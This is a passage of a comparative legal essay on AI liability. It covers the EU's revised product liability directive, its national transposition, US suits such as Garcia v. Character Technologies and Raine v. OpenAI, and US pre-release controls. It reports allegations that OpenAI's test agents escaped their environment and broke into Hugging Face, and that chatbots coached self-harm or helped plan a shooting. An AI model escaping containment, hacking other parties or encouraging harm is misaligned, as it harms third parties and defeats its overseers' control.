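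Under the 1985 directive, Marta would have to prove her injury, a defect in the lift and the link between them. Her medical records prove the injury. To prove the defect she needs the company's test results, which the directive gave her no right to see. A German judge could order the company to hand over some documents, but Marta would have to know enough to ask for the right ones. Even if an expert found that the May update was unsafe, the manufacturer could answer that the defect didn't exist when the lift went into service. She would then have to rely on national negligence law. She also couldn't claim for her phone under the directive, because the loss would fall below the €500 threshold for property damage.

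Under the new rules she starts with the same burden, but it gets lighter at several points. She first has to make the claim plausible, perhaps with statements from neighbours who noticed the doors closing early after the update. The judge must then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and can require it to explain that evidence in terms she can understand. The judge can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who attends a hearing. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the lift was defective.

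Suppose the company does comply, and the file shows that the control system kept no logs. The AI Act requires such logs, and the directive gives a product without legally required logging as an example of a breach that leads a court to presume a defect. Marta wouldn't have to show what the missing logs would have contained. The same presumption should follow if the company never tested the doors with slow walkers, provided the court reads the Act as requiring such a test. But a missing entry in the EU's database probably wouldn't help her, because the broken rule must protect against the kind of harm she suffered.

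The court also presumes that the defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect, and a fall is typical of doors that close too soon.

Even if the company has followed every rule and the documents are inconclusive, Marta may be able to rely on a lower standard of proof. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. German courts normally require near certainty, so if an expert put the chance of a defect at 60 percent, she would probably lose under the ordinary standard but might win under this one.

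The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions, for example with a recording showing that the doors were still open when Marta fell. It can also use the "development risk" defence by proving that even the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect. It can no longer avoid liability by pointing to the timing of the update. If its rebuttals and defence fail, Marta receives €50,000, including compensation for her phone, but no punitive damages.

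### Which countries are ready

Unlike the AI Act, the directive needs national laws to put it into effect, and the deadline for these is 9 December 2026. Reed Smith sorted all 27 countries by their progress in late summer, and the table below adds later news from Germany and Austria.

| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft prepared | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
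| First steps, no published draft | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some of the countries with drafts may have passed them since; the Netherlands and Slovakia were aiming for the autumn. Germany's parliament voted for its law on 8 October. Austria's draft was out for comment until 12 November, but the government had still not sent a final bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Januschewsky, who is about to release an app in Austria, thinks the new liability matters more to small software firms there than the AI Act does.

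The delays matter to injured people because they generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until a national law implements it. French judges will have to interpret existing French law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, and a victim might sue the French state for the delay, but neither is as good as a clear right to see the developer's files.

The directive mostly forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than its text, but it leaves them some choices. Finland won't allow the development risk defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. The Finnish and Swedish drafts also use softer wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for claimants like Marta to qualify for the lower standard of proof. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits this wording. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's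 New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences may lead claimants to look for the most favourable court.

Legal family explains little of this. France, a civil-law country, and Ireland, a common-law country, were equally late, while Germany finished well before Austria, which belongs to the same legal family. The two drafts with softer wording both come from countries of Scandinavian legal origin, but two drafts are weak evidence.

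### The law that would have helped Ana

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022, the same day as the revised directive (Wery, 2022, *Responsabilité des dommages créés par l'IA*). It concerned fault-based claims, which national law governs. Claimants would still have had to prove that someone had been careless, but the directive was meant to help them prove the rest of their claim.

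Someone suing over harm from AI has to show that the developer's carelessness affected what the system did, and that what the system did caused the harm. The second step is often visible, but the first is hard to prove because it happens inside the model. Under the proposal, a court could presume the first step if the claimant proved the second and a breach of a relevant duty, and if the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output. A court could also order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system before a lawsuit began, if the company had refused the claimant's request.

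The proposal would have improved Ana's position. She could have asked for the developer's records on its training data. If they showed that the developer had never checked the data for bias, a check the AI Act will require, the court could have presumed that this failure caused her low ranking. The proposal covered more than physical harm, so she could have recovered her lost salary where national law compensates that kind of loss. It also covered claims by companies and claims against careless users of AI, such as employers.

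The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, and formally did so on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). Its official reason was that it foresaw no agreement on the text. The withdrawal was also part of a campaign to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive.

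Something similar happened to the EU's directive on human rights in supply chains. Its 2026 revision removed the article that required member states to let victims sue companies for breaches (Rühl 2026, *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*). Rühl wants national governments to provide for such lawsuits anyway. In both cases the EU kept duties for companies but gave up a rule that would have made private lawsuits easier.

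### The argument in October 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident revived the question of liability, and on 22 October the parties that normally support Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, split over it in the European Parliament (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal of the AI liability law "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that its manufacturer is made to pay. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI, and she accused the Commission of scrapping rules to please President Trump.

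Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP who had led Parliament's work on amending the AI Act, replied that the Act already provides a full set of rules, some of which don't apply yet. Her group wants less regulation. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had similarly said in Dublin a week earlier that the Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents.

The disagreement doesn't follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss also belongs to the centre-right, but Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, lists him among the politicians who see gaps in the law (interview in Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

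Van Sparrentak's comparison of AI to a phone charger is weaker than it sounds, because the revised directive already treats the two much alike. Her point about testing is stronger. Hugging Face couldn't claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons. A developer can also escape liability by proving that it never put the system on the market or into service, which would often protect a company whose model is still in testing. A fine under the AI Act wouldn't compensate Hugging Face for its losses either.

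Kokalari reasonably argues that it's hard to know how much a new law would have to add, because no court has applied the revised directive yet and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are still a year or more away. But waiting won't help Ana, because the directive doesn't cover her kind of loss, however well courts apply it. Meanwhile, national courts are dealing with such cases. LeMagIT's *Devant le juge, qui est responsable des erreurs de l'IA ?* describes judges dividing responsibility between the makers and users of AI case by case, an approach usually associated with common-law courts.

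### Strict on paper

The hypothesis is that common-law countries rely more on liability after harm. For physical injuries, the written law of the EU's mostly civil-law members is evidence against this, because claimants there don't have to prove fault and now get help with evidence as well. Long before the EU adopted such rules, France's highest court held in 1930 that whoever has charge of a thing is liable for the harm it does, without proof of carelessness. But the 1985 directive also drew a good deal on strict liability for products, which common-law judges in the United States had developed in the 1960s.

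The duty to disclose evidence is another import of this sort. It had no equivalent in the 1985 directive, and the Belgian government acknowledges that it goes beyond what Belgian courts could order before. It is still much narrower than American discovery, since the claimant must already be in court with a plausible case and the judge decides what is relevant. The new directive does not change national rules on pre-trial disclosure. In Ireland, legal family therefore affects AI lawsuits through court procedure, because claimants can use common-law discovery as well as the new right. Claimants in Spain will have little besides the new right, once Spain passes a law to implement it.

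### Will anyone sue?

Few people used the 1985 directive, and a liability law that is rarely used makes little difference, however generous it is. A study supporting the Commission's 2018 evaluation of the directive found 798 claims between 2000 and 2016, about 47 a year, or one for every ten million people in the EU. The real number must be higher, since many claims end in a private settlement and no country kept a full count. But even ten times the recorded figure would be below 500 a year, while Americans file tens of thousands of product liability cases a year in their federal courts alone.

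People in civil-law countries don't seem generally reluctant to sue. In the 1990s the legal historian Christian Wollschläger counted about 123 civil lawsuits a year per 1,000 people in Germany and about 75 in the United States. The comparison is rough, because definitions of a lawsuit vary and many of the German cases were simple debt claims.

Part of the explanation is that European victims have less to sue for. Public health insurance pays most of their medical bills, although the insurer can take over that part of the claim and sue the manufacturer itself. Judges rather than juries set damages for pain and suffering, which in Germany rarely exceed about €1 million even for the worst injuries. The directive does not provide for punitive damages. NERA Economic Consulting estimated in 2013 that liability of all kinds cost about 1.7 percent of national income in the United States and 0.6 percent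 in the eurozone, with Britain in between. The estimate is only a rough guide, because it relied on insurance costs and NERA's client was an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce that campaigns against lawsuits.

Legal costs matter too. In most of Europe the loser pays both sides' costs. Under Germany's fee scales, losing a €50,000 case in the first court costs about €10,000, and we can suppose that a technical expert would add another €10,000. If Marta has a 30 percent chance of winning, her lawsuit is worth

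0.3 × €50,000 − 0.7 × €20,000 = €1,000

on average, and most people would not take that gamble. If the new presumptions raise her chance to 60 percent, the same sum comes to €22,000. In the Commission's evaluation, failure to prove the defect or the causal link accounted for 53 percent of rejected claims, so the presumptions address the most common reason for losing. This is a good reason to expect more claims, as the law blog Inside Privacy does.

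An American lawyer who took Marta's case for a third of the winnings would get less than €17,000. Expert witnesses could easily cost more than that, so many lawyers would turn her down. For moderate injuries, the German system may be easier to use because it has fixed fees and legal insurance is widespread. The American system has the advantage when injuries are very serious or very numerous.

When many people each suffer a small loss, such as a deleted photo collection, Europeans depend on collective actions. Since 2023, an EU directive has required every member state to let approved bodies, usually consumer organisations, sue on behalf of groups over breaches of the product liability rules or the AI Act. In the Netherlands, residents are normally part of a collective damages claim unless they opt out. In Germany, they have to sign up, and outside investors may take no more than 10 percent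 of the proceeds, which leaves them little reason to fund a case. Both are civil-law countries, so here again the rules depend on national choices within the same legal family.

The EU's statutes therefore impose stricter liability for AI injuries than its past claim rates would suggest. The new rules on evidence will probably increase European claims, but not to anywhere near American numbers. This will be easier to check because the new directive requires member states to publish their higher courts' final judgments in cases brought under it, and the Commission to collect those judgments in a public database.

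## American lawsuits over AI harm

No US federal statute determines who pays when an AI system injures someone. Claimants rely mainly on state law, much of which judges developed for railways, medicines and cars. Bereaved parents, a widow, at least ten state attorneys general and several nonprofits have sued AI companies. Some want compensation for a death, and others want a court order stopping companies from building better models.

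### What the claimant must prove

To win a negligence claim, the claimant must prove four things: the defendant owed them a duty of care, the defendant failed to take reasonable care, this failure caused harm, and the law compensates that kind of harm. To decide what care was reasonable, American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under this formula, a precaution was worth taking if it cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

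Suppose a chatbot company could spend $2 million a year on staff who take over conversations about self-harm. If this would prevent one death a year on average, and a jury values a death at $10 million, the company would be negligent not to do it. Both sides would dispute each of these numbers. The company would also say it couldn't have foreseen what its model would tell a particular user. Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, points out that developers of machine-learning systems don't specify how a system gets from input to output, so they often can't predict an output or explain it afterwards. A jury might accept that as an excuse or think it careless to release something so unpredictable to children.

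Product liability is strict in principle, and claims about AI usually concern defective design or missing warnings. In many states, a claimant proves a design defect by describing a reasonable alternative that would have been safer, so the parties argue over much of what they would in a negligence case. California law is more favorable to claimants. Since 1978, a claimant there has been able to win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. She can also show that the design caused her injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This shift in the burden of proof resembles the presumptions the EU adopted in 2024.

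American juries only have to find that a claim is more likely true than not, so a 60 percent chance of a defect would be enough for Marta in Los Angeles.

Ana would gain little from product liability in either place, since American courts generally don't award lost income under it without an injury or property damage. But she might be able to sue the developer of the hiring tool under discrimination law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California decided in 2024 that a rejected applicant could proceed against the maker of screening software as an agent of the employers who used it. In 2025 the judge let other applicants over 40 join the age-discrimination claim.

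### Mushrooms, rock songs and a mass shooting

A product liability claim requires a product, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's output is one. In 1991 a federal appeals court heard the case of two people who needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, as the EU's court later did with the horseradish article. But it accepted that aeronautical charts are products, since pilots use them like a compass, and suggested that faulty software might be similar. People use a chatbot as a tool, like a chart, but it gives advice in sentences, like a book.

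Legal protection for free speech is another obstacle. The First Amendment to the US Constitution often prevents people from recovering damages for the effects of books, films and music. In 1988, for example, a California court rejected a claim by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. Online companies are also protected by Section 230, part of a 1996 federal statute, which says a website is not to be treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Section 230 has defeated many claims against social media companies. It probably applies less well to chatbots, because the company's own model composes the answer, though a company could reply that the model only rearranges what users and other writers supplied.

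The claimant must also prove causation, which means showing that the harm wouldn't have happened without the defect or carelessness and that it was closely enough connected to it. Courts have traditionally treated suicide or a third person's crime as a separate decision that breaks the connection unless the defendant could have foreseen it.

A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI in federal court, saying that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply that it couldn't have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. She also faces a free-speech defence, and she answers that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

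### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. The app lets people talk to invented characters, and he became attached to one based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in federal court that October. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Tech Policy Press.

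Her lawyers focused on how the company had built and sold the app. According to Tech Justice Law Project, which represented her, they argued that the defendants recklessly designed a product that imitated a person and exploited users' psychology, then marketed it to children. This was sensible, since a claim about what the characters said would have looked much more like the Ozzy Osbourne case.

The defendants asked Anne Conway, a judge of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's account is true and decides only whether it would justify a claim. In her *Order* of 21 May 2025, Conway granted part of the request and refused most of it.

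| Question | Ruling | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the app a product? | Yes, for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas or expression | Where design ends and expression begins |
| Does the First Amendment protect the output? | The judge was not prepared to say so at that stage | Whether she or a higher court would say so later |
| Could Google be liable? | Yes, if the allegations are true | What Google actually contributed |
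| Did the defendants intentionally inflict emotional distress? | Claim dismissed | |

On the first question, Conway reasoned that Sewell's conversations may have harmed him, but that the alleged defects in the app had made those conversations possible. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* notes that Garcia had complained partly about the sexual nature of some conversations and what characters said about suicide. The ruling treats those remarks as expression and a failure to check users' ages as design. Many cases will fall between the two. For example, training a model to agree with its users is a design decision, but if the model then agrees with a suicidal user, the effects of that decision appear only in what the model says.

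In her ruling on speech, Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared chatbots with other protected media, and she wanted them to explain which similarities mattered. People have often exaggerated this ruling. Courthouse News, for example, reported her as saying that language models are not speech.

The free-speech organisation FIRE supported an immediate appeal, arguing in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without constitutional protection, people could use the unpredictability of litigation to make developers remove ideas they dislike. This is a serious objection to claims over what a chatbot says, but a much weaker one to a claim that an app for talking to characters created by strangers didn't check which users were children.

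The ruling on Google could matter to every company that supplies models to other businesses. Garcia alleged that Google staff had invented the underlying model and that Google had helped build it into the app. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* reports that the judge let her argue on this basis that Google had manufactured a component part. Under the same reasoning, someone injured by a small company's app might be able to sue the much richer company whose model it used.

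No appeals court considered any of this before the case ended. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant who fails to get a federal case dismissed has no automatic right to appeal straight away. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement included Google and the two founders, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good reason, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

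Conway's order doesn't bind other judges, because it came from a trial court. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death. Other claimants can still quote Conway's reasoning to support their own cases.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They claimed strict liability for a defective design and inadequate warnings, negligence, wrongful death and a violation of California's Unfair Competition Law. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant rather than an app designed for companionship, and Adam had started using it for homework, as many schoolchildren do.

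The parents' best evidence that the harm was foreseeable comes from OpenAI's own software. They allege that it flagged 377 of Adam's messages for signs of self-harm, but that the conversations continued and nobody intervened. They can argue that OpenAI had the warning signs in its records before he died, even though it could hardly have known in advance that this particular boy was at risk. In October 2025 they added an allegation that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide. If a jury believed this, it could find intentional misconduct, which would make punitive damages more likely.

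In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI said that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use. These arguments about causation and misuse wouldn't necessarily defeat the whole claim, because a California jury can reduce damages by the injured person's share of the blame. If it valued the loss at $10 million and thought Adam 40 percent responsible, it could award $6 million. The jury might also think that a company shouldn't expect a distressed 16-year-old to obey its terms of use.

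The complaint and the answer set out the dispute but don't settle any law, including whether a company that monitors conversations for danger must act on what it finds. If courts decide that it must, companies might monitor less to avoid knowing about danger, unless courts also treat a failure to monitor as careless.

His parents sought money and a court order requiring age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of being sued, although it's hard to know how much of this was due to the lawsuit and how much to the publicity.

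### Attorneys general as plaintiffs

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier also referred to Adam's death in the lawsuit he brought against OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices. Uthmeier wants Altman to pay personally for harm to Floridians.

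Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others. The states filed separately but used the same outside lawyers, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the complaints.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of coordinated agents that lasted about two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its models during testing, missed earlier signs that agents had escaped from the test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He calls the attack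 "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that OpenAI has obstructed his investigation, and says it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical reports and new safeguards OpenAI had published since July.

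This is public enforcement after harm. Bonta wants civil penalties, any profits from the risky practices, and an order to change them. California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. If each of the 80 losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the company misled 10 million Californians about its safety and the court counted one violation per person, the maximum would be $25 billion. Judges have discretion over the amount and would be very unlikely to go that high, but even a small fraction of that maximum would be a significant penalty for OpenAI.

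Bonta's other claim is public nuisance, an old common-law wrong that covers acts such as blocking a road or fouling a river. California put the rule into a civil code in 1872, despite its common-law tradition. Courts disagree about extending it to products. A California appeals court held in 2017 that companies that had promoted lead paint were responsible for the danger in older houses. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million judgment over opioid painkillers because it refused to apply nuisance law to the sale of lawful products. California's courts are therefore a fairly good place to try the argument. Bonta still has to show a danger to the general public, and Hugging Face is only one company, which is presumably why he stresses the other 80 incidents.

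Bonta is a Democrat and Uthmeier is a Republican, but their complaints both rely on consumer protection law and public nuisance. Party politics therefore doesn't seem to explain much about which states sue.

### Asking a judge to stop the next model

On 12 November, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to bar these companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of filing. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they also want the court to stop the companies from using AI to carry out or direct research on stronger systems by itself.

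The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies largely on the defendants' own warnings. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying there is about a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly." It also cites a document Anthropic filed before selling shares, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This warning matches Shavell's argument about ability to pay, and it explains why the nonprofits are seeking an injunction instead of waiting to sue for damages.

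Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs can ask for an injunction but not damages, and only if the unlawful practice cost them money or property. The nonprofits say Irreplaceable had to move resources from other work to deal with AI risks. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits may meet this requirement.

The nonprofits then have to show that the companies are doing something unlawful. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they object to, including developing superintelligence and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. Hacking is already illegal, but it is much harder to find an existing law against trying to build superintelligence, so the nonprofits will probably rely on public nuisance for that claim. California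 judges may also refuse an injunction that would require them to settle complex economic policy, which they tend to leave to the legislature or an agency. A request to halt the work of five of the world's leading AI companies seems likely to be refused for that reason.

If the nonprofits won, the order would be stricter than anything in the EU AI Act. A developer in Europe can release its most advanced model after testing it itself, whereas these companies couldn't legally build one. They would have to ask the judge to change the order, which would make the judge something like a licensing authority without engineers or a budget for testing. The judge would also have to decide what "more capable" means, for example whether the companies could finish a model that was better at mathematics but worse at finding security flaws.

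Florida has made a narrower request. In late September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction against new OpenAI models without independent guardrails, and wanted the company to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). If the court agreed and required outside approval, the order would amount to a 4 on the ex ante control scale, though only for OpenAI. The motion was still pending in mid-November (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The eight states want a similar order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

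After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. It didn't attribute the pause to the lawsuit, and the July break-in had already given it good reasons to stop. But it had done part of what Florida wanted before any judge ruled.

An injunction binds only the defendants, whereas a statute would also cover their current and future competitors. Five companies under a court order would have good reason to complain if a sixth were free to continue. A company could also face one lawsuit for developing AI too fast and another for agreeing with its rivals to slow down. Bot Mutiny mentions a CBS News report on a separate suit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

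### Bills to widen or narrow liability

In September 2025, Megan Garcia testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee and attached filings from her case, including the May order, as exhibits (Garcia, 2025). Less than two weeks later, Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would define AI systems as products and create a federal claim for injuries from defective design or inadequate warnings. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could all sue. Companies couldn't use their terms of service to escape liability, and states could keep stricter laws. The bill would remove the first obstacle that Garcia faced, but a claimant would still have to prove causation.

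Other legislators want to protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield them from many claims over mistakes that professionals such as doctors or lawyers make when using AI. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their systems work and where they fail. The idea is that a doctor, who knows the patient, is better placed than the developer to catch an error.

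| Measure | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Makes AI a product and creates a federal claim | Introduced September 2025, not passed |
| RISE Act (federal) | Protects developers when professionals use their systems | Introduced June 2025, not passed |
| Rhode Island S 358 | Strict liability for some injuries to people who weren't using the model | Introduced 2025, not passed that year |
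| California AB 316 | Stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously | Took effect January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Lets people injured by breaches of new chatbot rules sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Took effect January 2026 |
| Texas HB 149 | Creates duties that only the attorney general can enforce | Took effect January 2026 |

Both federal bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Democrats won control of Congress in November and have stressed the need to regulate AI. Durbin is retiring, so Hawley would need a new partner to reintroduce the AI LEAD Act.

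California's AB 316 may turn out to be important because it prevents a developer from arguing that an agent which broke into another company's servers did so by itself. The developer can still argue that it took reasonable care or that something else caused the damage.

### Liability by design or by default

Congress has never chosen lawsuits as the main way to control AI. President Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves, and attorneys general and nonprofits have sued partly because they couldn't get federal rules. On one view, the United States relies on liability law for AI because Congress hasn't acted.

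American judges created strict product liability to make manufacturers bear the cost of injuries from their products, and legislators have mostly chosen to leave it in place. Legislators can also limit lawsuits, as Congress did for websites in 1996. The House voted in May 2025 for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but Herbosch notes that the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state's negligence law, and California has added new grounds for suing.

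The remedies plaintiffs seek are a fairly good guide to which explanation applies. Garcia and the Raines mainly wanted compensation for a death, which American law provided for long before chatbots existed. Florida and the four nonprofits want conditions on future models. In most industries a legislature or an agency would set such conditions, so these plaintiffs are using lawsuits as a substitute for a statute. If Congress passed strict rules on advanced models, suits like theirs would probably become rarer, but bereaved parents would still sue.

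Supporters of litigation say that courts adapt faster than legislatures, and Garcia's case supports them. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022, and by May 2025 a judge had applied existing product law to it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the Act's rules on hiring software won't apply until December 2027. Courts can also look closely at one product's actual faults instead of having to guess, as legislatures do, which faults will matter.

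Critics reply that settlements create little law. Garcia's case ended with no verdict and no appeal, so the next family must argue again whether an app is a product. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that companies facing many similar claims can choose which ones to settle. A company has good reason to pay a sympathetic family before that family wins a damaging precedent, and to fight weaker cases up to an appeals court. Published rulings may then favour companies more than a typical case would justify.

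The critics are right about precedent, but settlements can still change what companies do. In November 2025, before it settled, Character Technologies stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. The four nonprofits' claims are the least likely to end with a confidential payment, because the nonprofits aren't asking for damages. Attorneys general do settle, as several did with Meta in August 2026, but they usually publish the terms, so other companies can read what the states expect.

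## American controls before release

In 2026 the federal government also began to influence when companies released their most capable models, although President Trump had promised the opposite. On his first day back in office, he had revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers to report their largest models to the government and share their safety tests. By the end of June 2026, his officials had made Anthropic withdraw two models and were approving OpenAI's customers one by one.

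### Thirty days' notice

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). An executive order directs federal departments and can't by itself create duties for companies. Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

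One was a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early.

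The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release. If partners have the model for two weeks, the government could have it 44 days before the public does. The test for which models are covered concerns only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological virus might not be covered.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interprets this as rejecting an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. It adds that a government test for dangerous abilities is exactly what such an agency would need.

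The disclaimer limits only section 3, and section 5 leaves the departments' existing legal powers unchanged. The Commerce Department already had the power to restrict exports and used it ten days later.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, which was on general sale. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

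Another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, saying it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government didn't publish evidence that would let outsiders judge who was right.

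The government had also helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic says that it, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break them. Cooperating before release, as the June order encouraged, did not protect the developer from a ban soon afterwards.

Lutnick relied on two powers. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a regulation lets the department require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown describes three ways in which the letter was new:

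- The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), as a controlled technology.
- It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely, without handing over the code, was not an export. A bill before Congress would have given it power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none.
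- It had never used the rule on military intelligence to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. The department lifted the controls before any court ruled on that question. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited a new evaluation of the risks that the models "now presented". Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

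### OpenAI's approved customers

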